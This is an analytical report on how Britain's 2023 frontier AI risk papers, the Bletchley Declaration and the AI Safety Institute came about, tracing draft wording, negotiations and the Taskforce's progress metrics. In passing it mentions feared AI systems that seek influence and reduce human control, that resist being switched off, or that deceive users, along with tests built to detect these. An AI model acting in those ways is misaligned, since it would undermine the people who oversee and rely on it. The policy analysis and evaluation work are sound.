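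In a statement about the meeting, reproduced in the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, Downing Street said that Sunak and the company heads had discussed voluntary safety measures and risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". That range is close to the main paper's later grouping of societal harms, misuse and loss of control. This supports the view that the papers explained earlier choices, since the prime minister had this outline five months before officials published the evidence for it.

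Two later sources also point to Downing Street's role. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. *Henry De Zoete*, an official UK Government biography, credits De Zoete, who was Sunak's AI adviser and is now the Institute's director, with leading the work to set up the Institute and the summit.

Sunak and Hogarth explain the Institute and the testing agreement differently. Hogarth credits the demonstrations and the published paper for both. On 26 October Sunak said that the UK was so well placed to create the Institute because the companies had already trusted it with privileged access to their models. A week later, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that the wider testing agreement was "made possible" by the decision he and Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, had taken to found institutes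 in both countries. Each man had an interest in his own version, since Sunak was praising his decisions and Hogarth was praising his team.

If the decisions came first, the papers still had uses. Officials had a summit date to meet and delegates to prepare, and *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, notes that bureaucracies are driven by deadlines and the need to generate activity for them. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead, and Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, thought he deserved credit for trying. But Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written just after the speech, called the approach to the summit "turbulent", with criticism of its narrow guest list and its focus on hypothetical dangers. A government facing that criticism could use a published body of evidence to defend its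 agenda.

Matt Clifford also gave MPs an explanation that did not depend on the papers. In a UK Parliament transcript from the week after the summit, he described the state of the technology when Sunak decided to hold the event, after 18 months of extraordinary investment in AI.

The view that the papers only explained earlier choices is an inference from the dates, and none of these writers or officials states it outright. By 26 October the companies had promised access, British officials had circulated a draft of the Declaration, and Sunak had decided to create the Institute, which he announced in the same speech as the papers.

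### A network of experts carried the ideas

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and bring them into policy. The scholarly paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* applies the term to researchers who worry about catastrophic harm from AI. It describes how they spread their ideas through online forums, career programmes and policy advocacy, and how they turn shared moral claims into technical solutions and recommendations for governments.

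On this account, the British papers were one sign of the network's influence. The same people could advise ministers in the spring, comment on the risk paper in the autumn and speak to delegates in November, so the texts would resemble one another even if nobody had copied from any of them. Bengio and Christiano, for example, advised the Taskforce and reviewed the main paper.

The word "frontier" is good evidence for this account. In 2023 Markus Anderljung and other researchers proposed "frontier AI regulation", meaning rules for the few models whose abilities might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Within months, four large developers had used the word for their new industry body, and in September ministers used it to rename the Taskforce. Anderljung and two others wrote the history that reports this, so he was describing the success of his own idea. Similarly, Hogarth had signed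 an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, months before ministers appointed him.

Some people who describe the network's influence approve of it. When Nitarshan Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen", and Clifford said few people deserved more credit for Britain's progress in building AI expertise within the state. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported both tributes. A supporter would say that the government had almost nobody who understood frontier models, so it recruited people who had spent years thinking about them, and they naturally brought their concerns with them.

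Critics of the same influence fear that people with a stake in one view of AI chose which risks the government would study, and that present-day harms received less attention as a result. Two days before the summit, Byline Times (2023) reported overlapping personal and financial ties among the Taskforce's advisers, partner organisations and their funders. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) attributes the debate's sharp turn towards catastrophic risk partly to American technology companies.

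The critics do not all have the same network in mind. Safety researchers and AI companies often worked together but did not always want the same things. TIME reports that in the summer of 2023 officials asked for the companies' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that the companies refused. This dispute suggests that officials, researchers and companies did not form a single bloc.

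The Blavatnik School of Government describes a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" among experts at Bletchley, who included people who feared an existential catastrophe, optimists about the technology, and "securo-pragmatists", who were mainly concerned with security. Anyone who credits or blames a network therefore has to show which of its ideas reached the final texts, and who put them there.

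### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Four kinds of evidence could help to decide between the accounts.

| Evidence | If evidence led to policy | If the decisions came first | If a network carried the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | Phrases appear in the papers' drafts, then in the Declaration | Phrases appear in the Declaration's drafts or the summit agenda, then in the papers | Phrases appear in the network's earlier writing, then in both |
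| Dates of decisions | Ministers decide after seeing drafts or the Taskforce's work | Ministers decide before either exists | Ministers decide after members of the network advise them |
| Developers' promises | Companies offer more once they have seen the evidence | Companies repeat what they offered in June | Companies accept terms that the network proposed |
| Authorship | Researchers' findings change what officials write | Officials write the papers to fit a settled plan | The same people write or review both the papers and the policy texts |

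A shared phrase does not show which writer used it first. Hogarth and Sunak both said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but this is a common British idiom that either could have used unprompted. Long or unusual phrases are better evidence of influence. Changes between the October draft and the final Declaration are especially useful because both texts are dated. But negotiators from other countries also asked for changes, so wording that moved closer to the papers could have come from them. The papers and the Declaration might also both have drawn on the guide to the summit's scope that officials published in September.

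Evidence that was written or presented only after ministers chose a policy cannot have persuaded them to choose it, but a decision that came after the evidence may still have had other causes. Delegates saw the Taskforce's demonstrations on 1 November, six days after Sunak announced the Institute, so their reactions cannot explain that decision. Hogarth's claim could still be right if Sunak and Donelan had seen the Taskforce's work privately before the decision.

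Ministers may also have decided on the Institute in stages, first whether to build a testing team, then whether to keep it, and finally what it would do. Evidence that came too late for the first decision could still have affected the later ones. The dated advice that officials sent to ministers would help to show whether it did.

The papers can explain a change in the developers' position only if the companies promised more in November than they had in June. In June, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had offered "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes, and TIME reports that Downing Street staff were still working out what this meant after Sunak had announced it. In November, Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen" the access they already gave. Reporting from the summit in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, Perrigo (2023) found the details of the new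 arrangement light.

Other companies may have been making the promise for the first time. A newcomer might have agreed because of the evidence, or because its rivals had agreed and it did not want to be the one that refused. Hogarth counts nine participating companies, Sunak's testing statement lists ten companies or divisions, and *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives seven.

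Authorship may be the hardest point to settle, because the department did not name the main paper's drafters. Hogarth described the demonstrations as the Taskforce's work but wrote that "the UK government" had published the paper, so his report does not show whether his researchers wrote it. If one group of officials drafted both the paper and the Declaration, similar wording might reflect only their writing habits. Overlapping membership does not prove the network's influence either, since few people understood frontier models in 2023 and any government would have consulted some of the same people. Stronger evidence would be a passage that changed after a member of the network commented on it, or advice from other experts that officials did not follow. The review panel's comments on the main paper could contain examples of both.

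## How the Bletchley Declaration got its wording

The October draft of the Declaration, which Milligan and Deutsch saw and quoted in part for Bloomberg, dates from about two weeks before the countries agreed the final text. The government published the main risk paper in between, so comparing the two versions can show whether the wording became closer to the paper.

The draft also had a predecessor, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set out the summit's scope on 25 September. Officials updated its web page until 31 October but list only changes to an event date, a summary of public engagement and the names of attendees, so the passages on risk presumably date from September.

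Nobody has published the whole October draft. Milligan and Deutsch quoted seven longer passages and a few shorter phrases from it, so a sentence that appears in the Declaration but not in their article may still have been in the draft. No other draft seems to have reached the press. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, ran its own story but took its quotations from the copy that Bloomberg had seen. It added two phrases, "shared approach" and "appropriate measures". The second also appears among the September objectives and may have come from there.

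| | Scope guide, 25 September | Draft, 16 October | Main paper, 25 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over AI | Systems "we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions" | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | Some experts fear systems "will seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
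| Worst harm | "significant harm, including the loss of life" | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | Loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Abilities that cause concern | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "most dangerous capabilities" | "dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| Narrow AI | In scope "in some cases" | In scope "in some cases" | Outside the paper's coverage | In scope where "relevant" |
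| Testing | "evaluating model capabilities" and new standards | "clear evaluation metrics" | Testing is "ad-hoc", with "no established standards" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| Developers | "appropriate measures" for individual organisations | "particularly strong responsibility" for "potentially dangerous" capabilities | May lack incentives to invest in safety | "particularly strong responsibility", above all for "potentially harmful" systems |

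### Loss of control

In the draft, officials wrote that the most significant risks of frontier AI came from deliberate misuse or from "issues of control", in which AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The ten-word phrase from "seek" to "control" appears twice in the UK Government's main risk paper, in the summary that opens the section on loss of control and in its list of causes, and the paper later uses close variations. Two writers working separately would be very unlikely to produce the same ten words. The September guide has no similar wording, so the phrase probably entered British drafting between 25 September and 16 October.

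A country that agreed to that sentence in the draft would have gone further than the British government did in its own discussion paper. In the paper, officials attributed the fear to "some experts", added that it was contested, and called the resulting catastrophe a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk. They asked governments in the draft to make the claim themselves, qualified only by "may", and to rank the risk among the most significant.

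The countries agreed to milder wording. In the UK Government's final text, "substantial risks may arise" from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This version drops the ranking, changes "arise" to "may arise", and no longer mentions AI systems with aims of their own. Alignment covers a wide range of problems, from a chatbot that misreads an instruction to a system that resists being switched off. Governments could therefore agree to the sentence whether they feared the second problem or thought it was science fiction.

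The replacement resembles the wording British officials used in September, when they wrote of systems "aligned with our values and intentions". The negotiators kept the idea of intent but left out values, perhaps because "our values" would have been awkward in a text that both China and the United States had to accept. They also added that AI's capabilities are "hard to predict", as officials had said in the September guide.

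The change broadened the text in one respect. The draft sentence described only AI systems acting to gain influence, while "issues of control" could also include people gradually handing over decisions, the other process the main paper describes.

The Declaration does not use "loss of control", the British government's own name for this risk. The draft already had "issues of control", so officials may have softened the label before circulating the text. They kept using the original term in their own publications. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) lists a Bletchley roundtable titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". The overall chair's summary, also from the UK government, reported that participants considered loss of control a particularly pressing source of harm. After the summit, Clifford named misuse and loss of control as the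 two biggest potential risks in *What does the future of AI look like?*, an article for a government website.

### From "dangerous" to "harmful"

The word "dangerous" appears four times in the passages of the draft that Milligan and Deutsch quoted and nowhere in the Declaration. "The most dangerous capabilities" became "the most significant capabilities", and narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities" became narrow AI with "capabilities that cause harm". The draft used "potentially dangerous" twice, when it called on developers to take special responsibility for such capabilities and to reveal their plans for monitoring them. The Declaration has "potentially harmful" in both places. So many substitutions suggest that someone objected to the word itself and officials removed it throughout.

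In early September the UK government announced that the summit would concentrate on risks from the "potentially dangerous capabilities" of the most powerful systems. That phrase gives testers something to look for, such as skill at finding weaknesses in software. "Significant capabilities" is much less specific, because it also covers great skill at designing medicines.

The old wording remained in texts that other governments did not have to approve. In the roundtable summaries, a chair warned that nobody could withdraw an open model with "dangerous capabilities" once a developer had released it. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reproduced the Declaration, summarised it as dealing with "the dangers" of frontier models.

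Negotiators made other small changes that gave governments more latitude. They changed "must" to "should" in the draft's statement that AI must be human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible, and they replaced "clear" evaluation metrics with "appropriate" ones. Clear metrics would let outsiders compare one country's results with another's, but each government can decide what is appropriate. The rest of that passage did not change, including a commitment to "developing relevant public sector capability". So at least nine days before British officials published the main paper, which remarked that there was little government capacity to check models, they had already asked other countries to support government expertise in AI.

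The sentence on developers may have become stronger. The draft placed a special responsibility on those who develop "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" capabilities. The final version places it on everyone developing frontier AI, and "in particular" on those with the most powerful systems. It also lists safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet that responsibility, although Milligan and Deutsch may have left this part out when quoting the draft. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who directed a Cambridge research programme on the future of AI, approved of the emphasis on developers, whom he described as mostly well-resourced technology companies.

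The draft's "significant, even catastrophic" harm became "serious, even catastrophic" harm in the Declaration, probably because an editor had just replaced "dangerous" with "significant" later in the sentence and did not want to use the word twice. The word "catastrophic" was not in the September guide. In the body of the main paper, officials applied it only to loss of control, but in both versions of the Declaration it covers harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional". That includes an attack by terrorists who use AI to help make a biological weapon, so a government could agree that AI might cause a catastrophe without believing that it might turn against people. This may be why the word stayed and the sentence about AI seeking influence was cut.

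### Where "significant risks" appears

Hogarth later quoted the words "poses significant risks" as the consensus that countries had reached at Bletchley. In the Declaration, those words are about AI in general. They follow a list of areas where people already encounter AI, including housing, jobs, education, health and justice. The countries wrote that AI "also poses significant risks, including in those domains of daily life". The same paragraph deals with fairness, privacy and bias.

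Most statements in the declaration's paragraph on frontier AI are conditional, such as that risks "may" arise and that there is "potential" for serious harm. But the paragraph opens with the unconditional statement that "particular safety risks arise" at the frontier. Hogarth's reading is therefore defensible, since the countries did agree that frontier models carried risks. However, the sentence he quoted would be just as true if the only problem were a biased recruitment tool. Ó hÉigeartaigh read the text similarly on the day it came out, as consensus that frontier systems "represent significant risks".

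### Changes to the definition of frontier AI

Officials repeated their September definition of frontier AI almost word for word in the main paper and cited the September guide as the source. In the Declaration, negotiators kept "match or exceed" and specified that frontier AI included foundation models. They also changed the description of models that "can perform" many tasks to "could perform".

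They also changed where narrow AI belonged. A narrow system does one task or a few related ones, such as playing chess or predicting a protein's shape. Narrow systems matter to safety mainly because of their uses in biology. According to the main paper, specialised tools could already generate new proteins with single, simple functions and help researchers engineer biological agents with particular combinations of properties. Developers often released them openly, which made safeguards difficult. A testing programme that covered only general-purpose models like ChatGPT would miss these tools.

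In September, officials expected to find the most potentially dangerous abilities in the best general-purpose models and "in some cases specific narrow AI". The October draft has the same phrase. This part of the draft cannot have come from the main paper, which excludes powerful narrow systems such as AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the image generator DALL·E 3.

The paper differs less from the other texts than it appears to. Its first diagram includes narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, in the summit's scope. Its section on biological risks also discusses a later version of AlphaFold, because a general-purpose model can operate specialised tools and make them easier to use. Officials had limited what the paper would cover without changing their view of what the summit should discuss.

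In the Declaration, negotiators changed "the 'frontier' of general-purpose AI" to "the 'frontier' of AI" and added "relevant specific narrow AI" to the definition. The new definition is hard to interpret because the condition about matching or exceeding "today's most advanced models" comes after the narrow systems, and it is unclear how anyone would compare a protein-design tool with a chatbot. The British government soon went back to its older definition. Clifford's article after the summit defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and does not mention narrow ones.

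### What the paper and the Declaration each left out

The Declaration leaves out four economic concerns from the main paper: competition between developers, weak incentives to invest in safety, market concentration and disruption to jobs. It mentions employment only as an area where people already use AI, and investment only to say that it is speeding up. It also omits the paper's discussion of open models and its acknowledgement that experts disagreed about the worst risks.

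The British first draft probably left these subjects out, so negotiators did not have to remove them. The drafters had little reason to include them, since officials had already left mass automation to other forums in September and none of the five summit objectives dealt with competition or market power. Adding them later would have been difficult because the governments were rivals. In the paper, officials wrote about collective action problems among countries as well as companies, but at the summit Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told delegates that "we will compete as nations", according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

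The Declaration also contains much that the paper does not. The countries welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity and bridge the digital divide, and linked AI to the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. They referred to existing international forums five times and to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" twice. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the draft promoted AI's benefits for health, education, science and clean energy. The final Declaration's list also includes food security, biodiversity and climate.

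No government has published its proposed amendments, but the content of some of these passages suggests where they may have come from. "Pro-innovation" regulation was the British government's slogan, from the title of its March white paper. The passage on "classifications and categorisations of risk" fits the European Union's AI Act, then still under negotiation, which sets stricter rules for AI uses that carry more risk. The reference to "common principles and codes of conduct" fits the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that British officials had mentioned in September as existing work. The development passages would have appealed to countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

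British officials had wanted to leave wider harms such as bias, discrimination and misinformation largely to other bodies. In the Declaration, the countries called issues such as fairness, privacy and deceptive content "critically important" and affirmed the "urgency" of addressing them, but they welcomed efforts to do so in existing forums and reserved the new programme of work for frontier AI. A country that cared mainly about present-day harms could point to this wording, and Britain kept its narrow agenda for later meetings.

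### The negotiation

The two British negotiators had different backgrounds. Jonathan Black had been a senior Brexit negotiator, a deputy national security adviser and the prime minister's "sherpa", or personal representative, in preparing for G7 and G20 summits, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*. Clifford was new to diplomacy. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, he said that he had worked on the summit for ten weeks and would have benefited from a crash course in how governments make decisions. He had thought about what Britain wanted on AI and what it could offer in return, but found that every conversation with a company or country was part of a larger relationship. Large technology companies, for example, were unhappy about Britain's online safety bill, which was then going through Parliament.

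Clifford said the summit had two layers. The global one included China, and the organisers said from the first day that they expected it to be "thin". The other, among Western governments, was "quite thick and getting thicker". The Declaration belonged to the global layer. The Blavatnik School of Government described it as "relatively thin on detail", and Clifford said this thinness was deliberate.

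Britain drafted the declaration. Its October draft set out a complete position for other governments to accept or amend, and someone familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the British government was close to a final version. All seven of the longer passages that Bloomberg quoted from the draft changed before 1 November, though some by only a word or two.

Britain also hoped for follow-up meetings every six months, according to another of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, but in the Declaration the countries wrote only that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Alongside the draft, officials had proposed a yearly expert report on AI science, whose authors the participating countries would nominate. The Declaration does not mention this report, and the countries promised only to support an international research network.

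Among the other parties, the European Commission has the best-documented position. Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, which was already one of Britain's five objectives in nearly the same words. It also wanted any agreement to fit with the EU's AI legislation, including a focus on cyber attacks and on losing control of advanced systems. The Commission therefore seems an unlikely source of the objection to the sentence on control, although it may have preferred different wording.

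There is much less evidence about what the United States asked for. In Bloomberg's report from the summit, an American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the event and the policy announcements around it. Anand Menon, who ran a British think tank, thought the United States had "cut across" the summit by announcing its own safety institute there, while Kamala Harris gave a speech elsewhere. A British official replied that Washington had told London about the institute months before. The dispute was about who would lead, and neither side mentioned the text of the Declaration.

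The available testimony gives little support to the obvious suspicion that China weakened the text. Clifford said that the decision to invite China was unpopular with some members of Sunak's own party. He travelled to Beijing with other members of the summit team, and found that they were "pushing on an open door". Chinese experts listed very similar risks to those listed by Western safety researchers. The presentation at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as AI systems that copy themselves. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reported that several Chinese academics who attended the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than those in the Declaration to address AI's "existential risk to humanity".

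Academics do not negotiate for the Chinese government, however, and Clifford had an interest in describing the talks as a success. He also thought the timing had helped. In late 2023, American export controls on advanced chips seemed to be working and China felt it was behind, which he thought made it more willing to talk. By the time of the interview, Chinese confidence had recovered, and he doubted a summit in May 2024 would have achieved even the Declaration. He valued the text as a record of language both sides had accepted when they could agree.

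British ministers kept China at some distance during the event. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions among "like-minded countries". China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, nevertheless attended closed government meetings on the second day, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, although nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time.

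None of the negotiators has said publicly who wanted the sentence about AI seeking influence removed. Bloomberg reported that officials had circulated the draft to attendees, and if these included companies or researchers, one of them may have asked for the change rather than a government. British ministers may also have reconsidered after reading the draft's language in the press.

### Who agreed to the text

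The Declaration has no signatures. It ends with the UK Government's list of "the countries represented" and a note that "countries" includes international organisations acting within their legal powers. The note allowed the European Union to take part in its own right alongside six of its members. Few heads of government attended the summit. According to Bloomberg, Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader there besides the UK prime minister.

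CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* identified nine countries that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, all of which were already working on AI.

| Membership in 2023 | Countries that agreed the Declaration |
|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
| OECD or Global Partnership on AI, outside the G7 | Australia, Brazil, Chile, India, Ireland, Israel, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye |
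| None of the three | China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates |

New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, which brought the total to 29 countries and the European Union.

Joining the Declaration was a larger step for the countries in the last row than for the others, because they had not taken part in those groups' earlier work on AI. They also had reason to read "existing international fora" differently, and the phrase was vague enough to allow this. An American official might have thought first of the G7 or the OECD, while a Kenyan or Chinese official would more naturally have thought of the United Nations.

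### How the paper and the draft came to share a phrase

The phrase about AI systems seeking influence was in the draft declaration by 16 October and on Bloomberg's website by 19 October, about a week before the main paper came out, so it could not have come from the published paper. British officials were probably working on both documents at the same time and shared text between them. They had also reused text from the September guide in the main paper, which opens with the same sentence about living "in the midst of a technological revolution" and repeats the guide's examples of what AI could do for medicine and transport.

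It is harder to tell which document had the phrase first. The paper uses it to introduce a long argument about what would make an AI system act against human control and what abilities it would need to succeed. The draft Declaration has only a single clause with no explanation, as a summary of an existing argument would. The expert panel had also commented on a version of the paper before publication, so the paper must have existed in draft for some time. These points favour the paper as the source, but someone could have written the clause for the Declaration and expanded it later, or both teams could have taken it from an internal briefing. The appearance of "catastrophic" in the same three weeks also fits shared drafting, though the word was common enough in debates about AI to have come from elsewhere.

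If publishing the paper affected the Declaration, they should share wording that is missing from both the September guide and the October draft. The best candidates are weak evidence. Negotiators changed "issues of control" to "unintended issues of control", and the paper repeatedly refers to "unintended goals", but "unintended" is also a natural contrast to "intentional misuse" earlier in the sentence. The Declaration also mentions disinformation, which has its own section in the paper, but other governments could have raised this familiar concern without reading the paper, and the October draft may already have included it.

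The schedule left little time for the published paper to influence the Declaration's wording. The target date for agreeing the wording was 25 October, the same date shown on the paper's web page. Delegations could have changed their minds in the following week or received the paper privately in advance, but Milligan and Deutsch did not mention a risk paper among the documents that officials circulated with the draft.

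The UK government said on the paper's download page that it had written the paper to inform discussions at the summit. British officials did not claim that the paper had shaped the Declaration. In its chair's summary, the government cited the Declaration's commitment to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, then called the paper "an initial step" towards it. On that account, the paper was Britain's first contribution to the work the countries agreed to do, although it came out a week before they agreed.

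The paper may therefore have influenced the drafting before it was published, but the drafting history does not show that it did so afterwards. Any such early influence had little effect on what the countries agreed, because negotiators dropped the only distinctive phrase that the paper shared with the October draft.

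## How the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute

Sunak and Donelan had to negotiate the Declaration with other governments, but not the Institute. They could also act on evidence from inside Donelan's department before anyone published it. The best public record of that evidence is the series of progress reports that Hogarth began on 7 September 2023.

### What the progress reports recorded

Hogarth modelled his reports on the updates that start-ups send to investors, and he called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government", but legally it was an ordinary part of the science department. In the first report, the UK Government said that the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, answered for the Taskforce's spending and that the Treasury applied its usual controls.

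Hogarth wrote that report partly to answer people who thought a government could not do this work. He quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had said of AI in May that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth responded by hiring researchers and publishing a running total of their combined years of experience with frontier AI. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) called this total the organisation's "core KPI" (key performance indicator).

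| Date | Combined years of experience | Technical researchers | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | Not given |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 | Not given | 4 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | Not given | 11 |
| February 2024 | 168 | 23 | Over 20 |
| May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 | Not given |

The Taskforce's first four partners were ARC Evals, the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, the Center for AI Safety and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that sent its two co-founders to design tests of AI's social effects. By the end of October it had added Gryphon Scientific, which advised on biosecurity, and Apollo Research, which tested whether models might deceive their users. These organisations gave the Taskforce skills that a small team of machine learning researchers would not have had.

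The advisory board connected the Taskforce to the security services. Besides Keast-Butler of GCHQ, its members included Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Hogarth explained that several of the risks from frontier AI involved national security.

Testers also need computing power. Questioning a model takes little, but training it further or studying its internal workings takes many specialised chips. In the UK Government's second progress report on the Taskforce, Hogarth complained of a "compute divide" between companies and public researchers. The Taskforce had helped the department and the University of Bristol to launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that would have thousands of these chips. It was not yet built, so in the meantime his researchers relied on infrastructure they were setting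 up with Downing Street's data science team.

Hogarth also promised four demonstrations for the summit, on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Two days before delegates saw them, he wrote that he expected them to be the "most compelling and nuanced" presentations of frontier risks that any government had given.

In September, Hogarth asked for more researchers and partners before the summit, which was eight weeks away, but not for a permanent institute. His best argument for permanence came in the second report, where he predicted that a handful of companies would finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024. A team that broke up after the summit would have missed those models. But he published that report, in which he welcomed Sunak's decision to create the Institute, on 30 October, four days after Sunak announced it, so only the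 September report could have influenced the decision.

### What years of experience can show

The total was a reasonable measure of recruitment, which Hogarth called the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. Companies paid far more than the government and offered more prestige. A researcher who had worked on large models would know how to draw out abilities that a model does not show at first. Developers also had some reason to take such people more seriously than ordinary civil servants.

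The measure was less precise than it looked, because Hogarth did not define experience in "frontier AI". If the 23 researchers of February 2024 had the 168 years between them, they averaged just over seven years each. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, so some of that experience must have come from earlier kinds of machine learning. Such experience is useful to a tester, but it differs from having worked on models like GPT-4.

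The team's combined experience also did not reflect how much time people gave to the work. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped plan the research programme, had returned to academic work by February 2024. By then Hogarth and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI's social harms whom he had announced in October, had also agreed to find another way of working together. The total tripled in the seven weeks before the summit but grew by only 12 per cent in the next three months. In September Hogarth had planned to make the team another ten times larger, but by January its combined experience was a little over three times its September level.

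Hogarth's total of 150 years of AI experience also leaves out much of the knowledge that testers need. A biologist can judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, and a security specialist can judge whether its code would break into a network, but they would add little to the total unless they had worked on AI as well. The total also doesn't show whether any company had given the team a model to test, and the team could not find a model's risks without access to it.

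It would have been more informative to report how many models the team tested before release, how long it had for each, what faults it found that the developer had missed, and what the developer then changed. Hogarth was aware of the weakness from the beginning. He wrote in September that the department had increased its capacity by an order of magnitude "if this is our metric", and in 2024 he moved towards reporting what the team had done. In February he said that pre-deployment testing had begun. In the Institute's fourth progress report, in May, he dropped the years of experience and listed three "products": a round of tests on publicly available models, an interim international report on AI science, and Inspect, free software for running evaluations.

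### When ministers decided

Sunak announced the Institute on 26 October, but a draft agenda for the summit had already referred to establishing an AI safety institute. The Guardian saw the draft earlier that month, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. Sunak's advisers were then visiting China, the United States and the European Union to seek agreement on the Declaration. They were also promoting the Taskforce for a global role, so the institute in the draft may have been an international body rather than the British one Sunak later announced. The draft is good evidence that officials were planning a new institution before the risk papers came out, but weaker evidence that ministers had already decided to turn the Taskforce into one.

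Donelan wrote to the House of Lords committee on 2 November that Sunak had announced the Institute on 26 October, before the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, also published on 2 November, said the Institute would put the Taskforce on a "permanent footing" after "two days of praise" for its work. A reader could easily conclude that the praise at Bletchley had led to the decision. CSIS also treated 2 November as the day Britain announced its institute, which made it look as though Washington had announced its own first.

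*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper, justified making the Taskforce permanent on the grounds that its objective, the safe development and use of advanced AI, had "only become more pressing". It also referred readers to the main risk paper for a detailed account of the "significant risks". Ministers were therefore using the risk paper to justify the Institute within days of the risk paper's publication, which is the clearest link between the two. This does not show that the risk paper, or a draft of it, had persuaded them, since they had already turned the Taskforce towards safety research in June.

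### Three functions and no powers

In the founding paper, ministers said the Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would start with three functions.

- It would develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems, on its own and with outside organisations.
- It would carry out basic research on AI safety, especially where companies and universities were doing too little. One example was the tendency of testers to underestimate what a model can do.
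- It would help companies, governments, researchers and the public to exchange information. Competition law and trade secrets limit what rival firms can tell one another, so ministers suggested that the Institute could act as a trusted intermediary.

The planned evaluations followed the structure of the main risk paper quite closely.

| Main risk paper, October 2023 | Demonstrations, 1 November 2023 | Founding paper, 2 November 2023 | Third progress report, February 2024 |
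|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse | Dual-use abilities, including help with cyber crime, weapons, persuasion and disinformation | Misuse, limited to chemical and biological abilities and cyber attacks |
| Societal harms | Societal harm | Societal impacts, including bias, privacy and effects on democracy | Societal impacts |
| Loss of control | Loss of human control | Loss of control | Autonomous systems |
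| Unreliable safeguards | None | Safety and security of systems | Safeguards |
| Unpredictable new abilities | Unpredictable progress | None | None |

The row on societal harms is the most useful for working out what influenced the Institute's design. The summit's scope largely excluded these harms, so officials did not take this part of the programme from its agenda. They could have taken it from the main paper, but Hogarth had already recruited the Collective Intelligence Project to design social evaluations by 7 September, seven weeks before the paper came out. The paper may describe work that the Taskforce had already begun, and the same department produced both documents.

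The Taskforce's researchers became the Institute, with Hogarth as chair and the same advisory board. The department's policy officials kept the Taskforce's original economic work, such as finding uses for AI in public services.

Ministers wrote that the Institute was "not a regulator" and would not decide how the government regulated AI. It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for any company's decision to release one. Its evaluations would have no pass mark. Ministers acknowledged, as officials had in the main paper, that tests might not find the limits of a model's abilities or confirm that its safeguards worked, and they described the results as an early warning for governments and companies.

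One advantage of this design is that a company may share more with a scientist than with an official who can fine it. It also let the Institute begin work without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. But a developer could ignore a bad result. Ministers said they were working on ways for companies to respond to the Institute's findings, "taking action where governments identify potential risks", but they proposed no penalty for a company that did nothing. They also said only that they would "seek" the same model access for the Institute that companies had promised the Taskforce.

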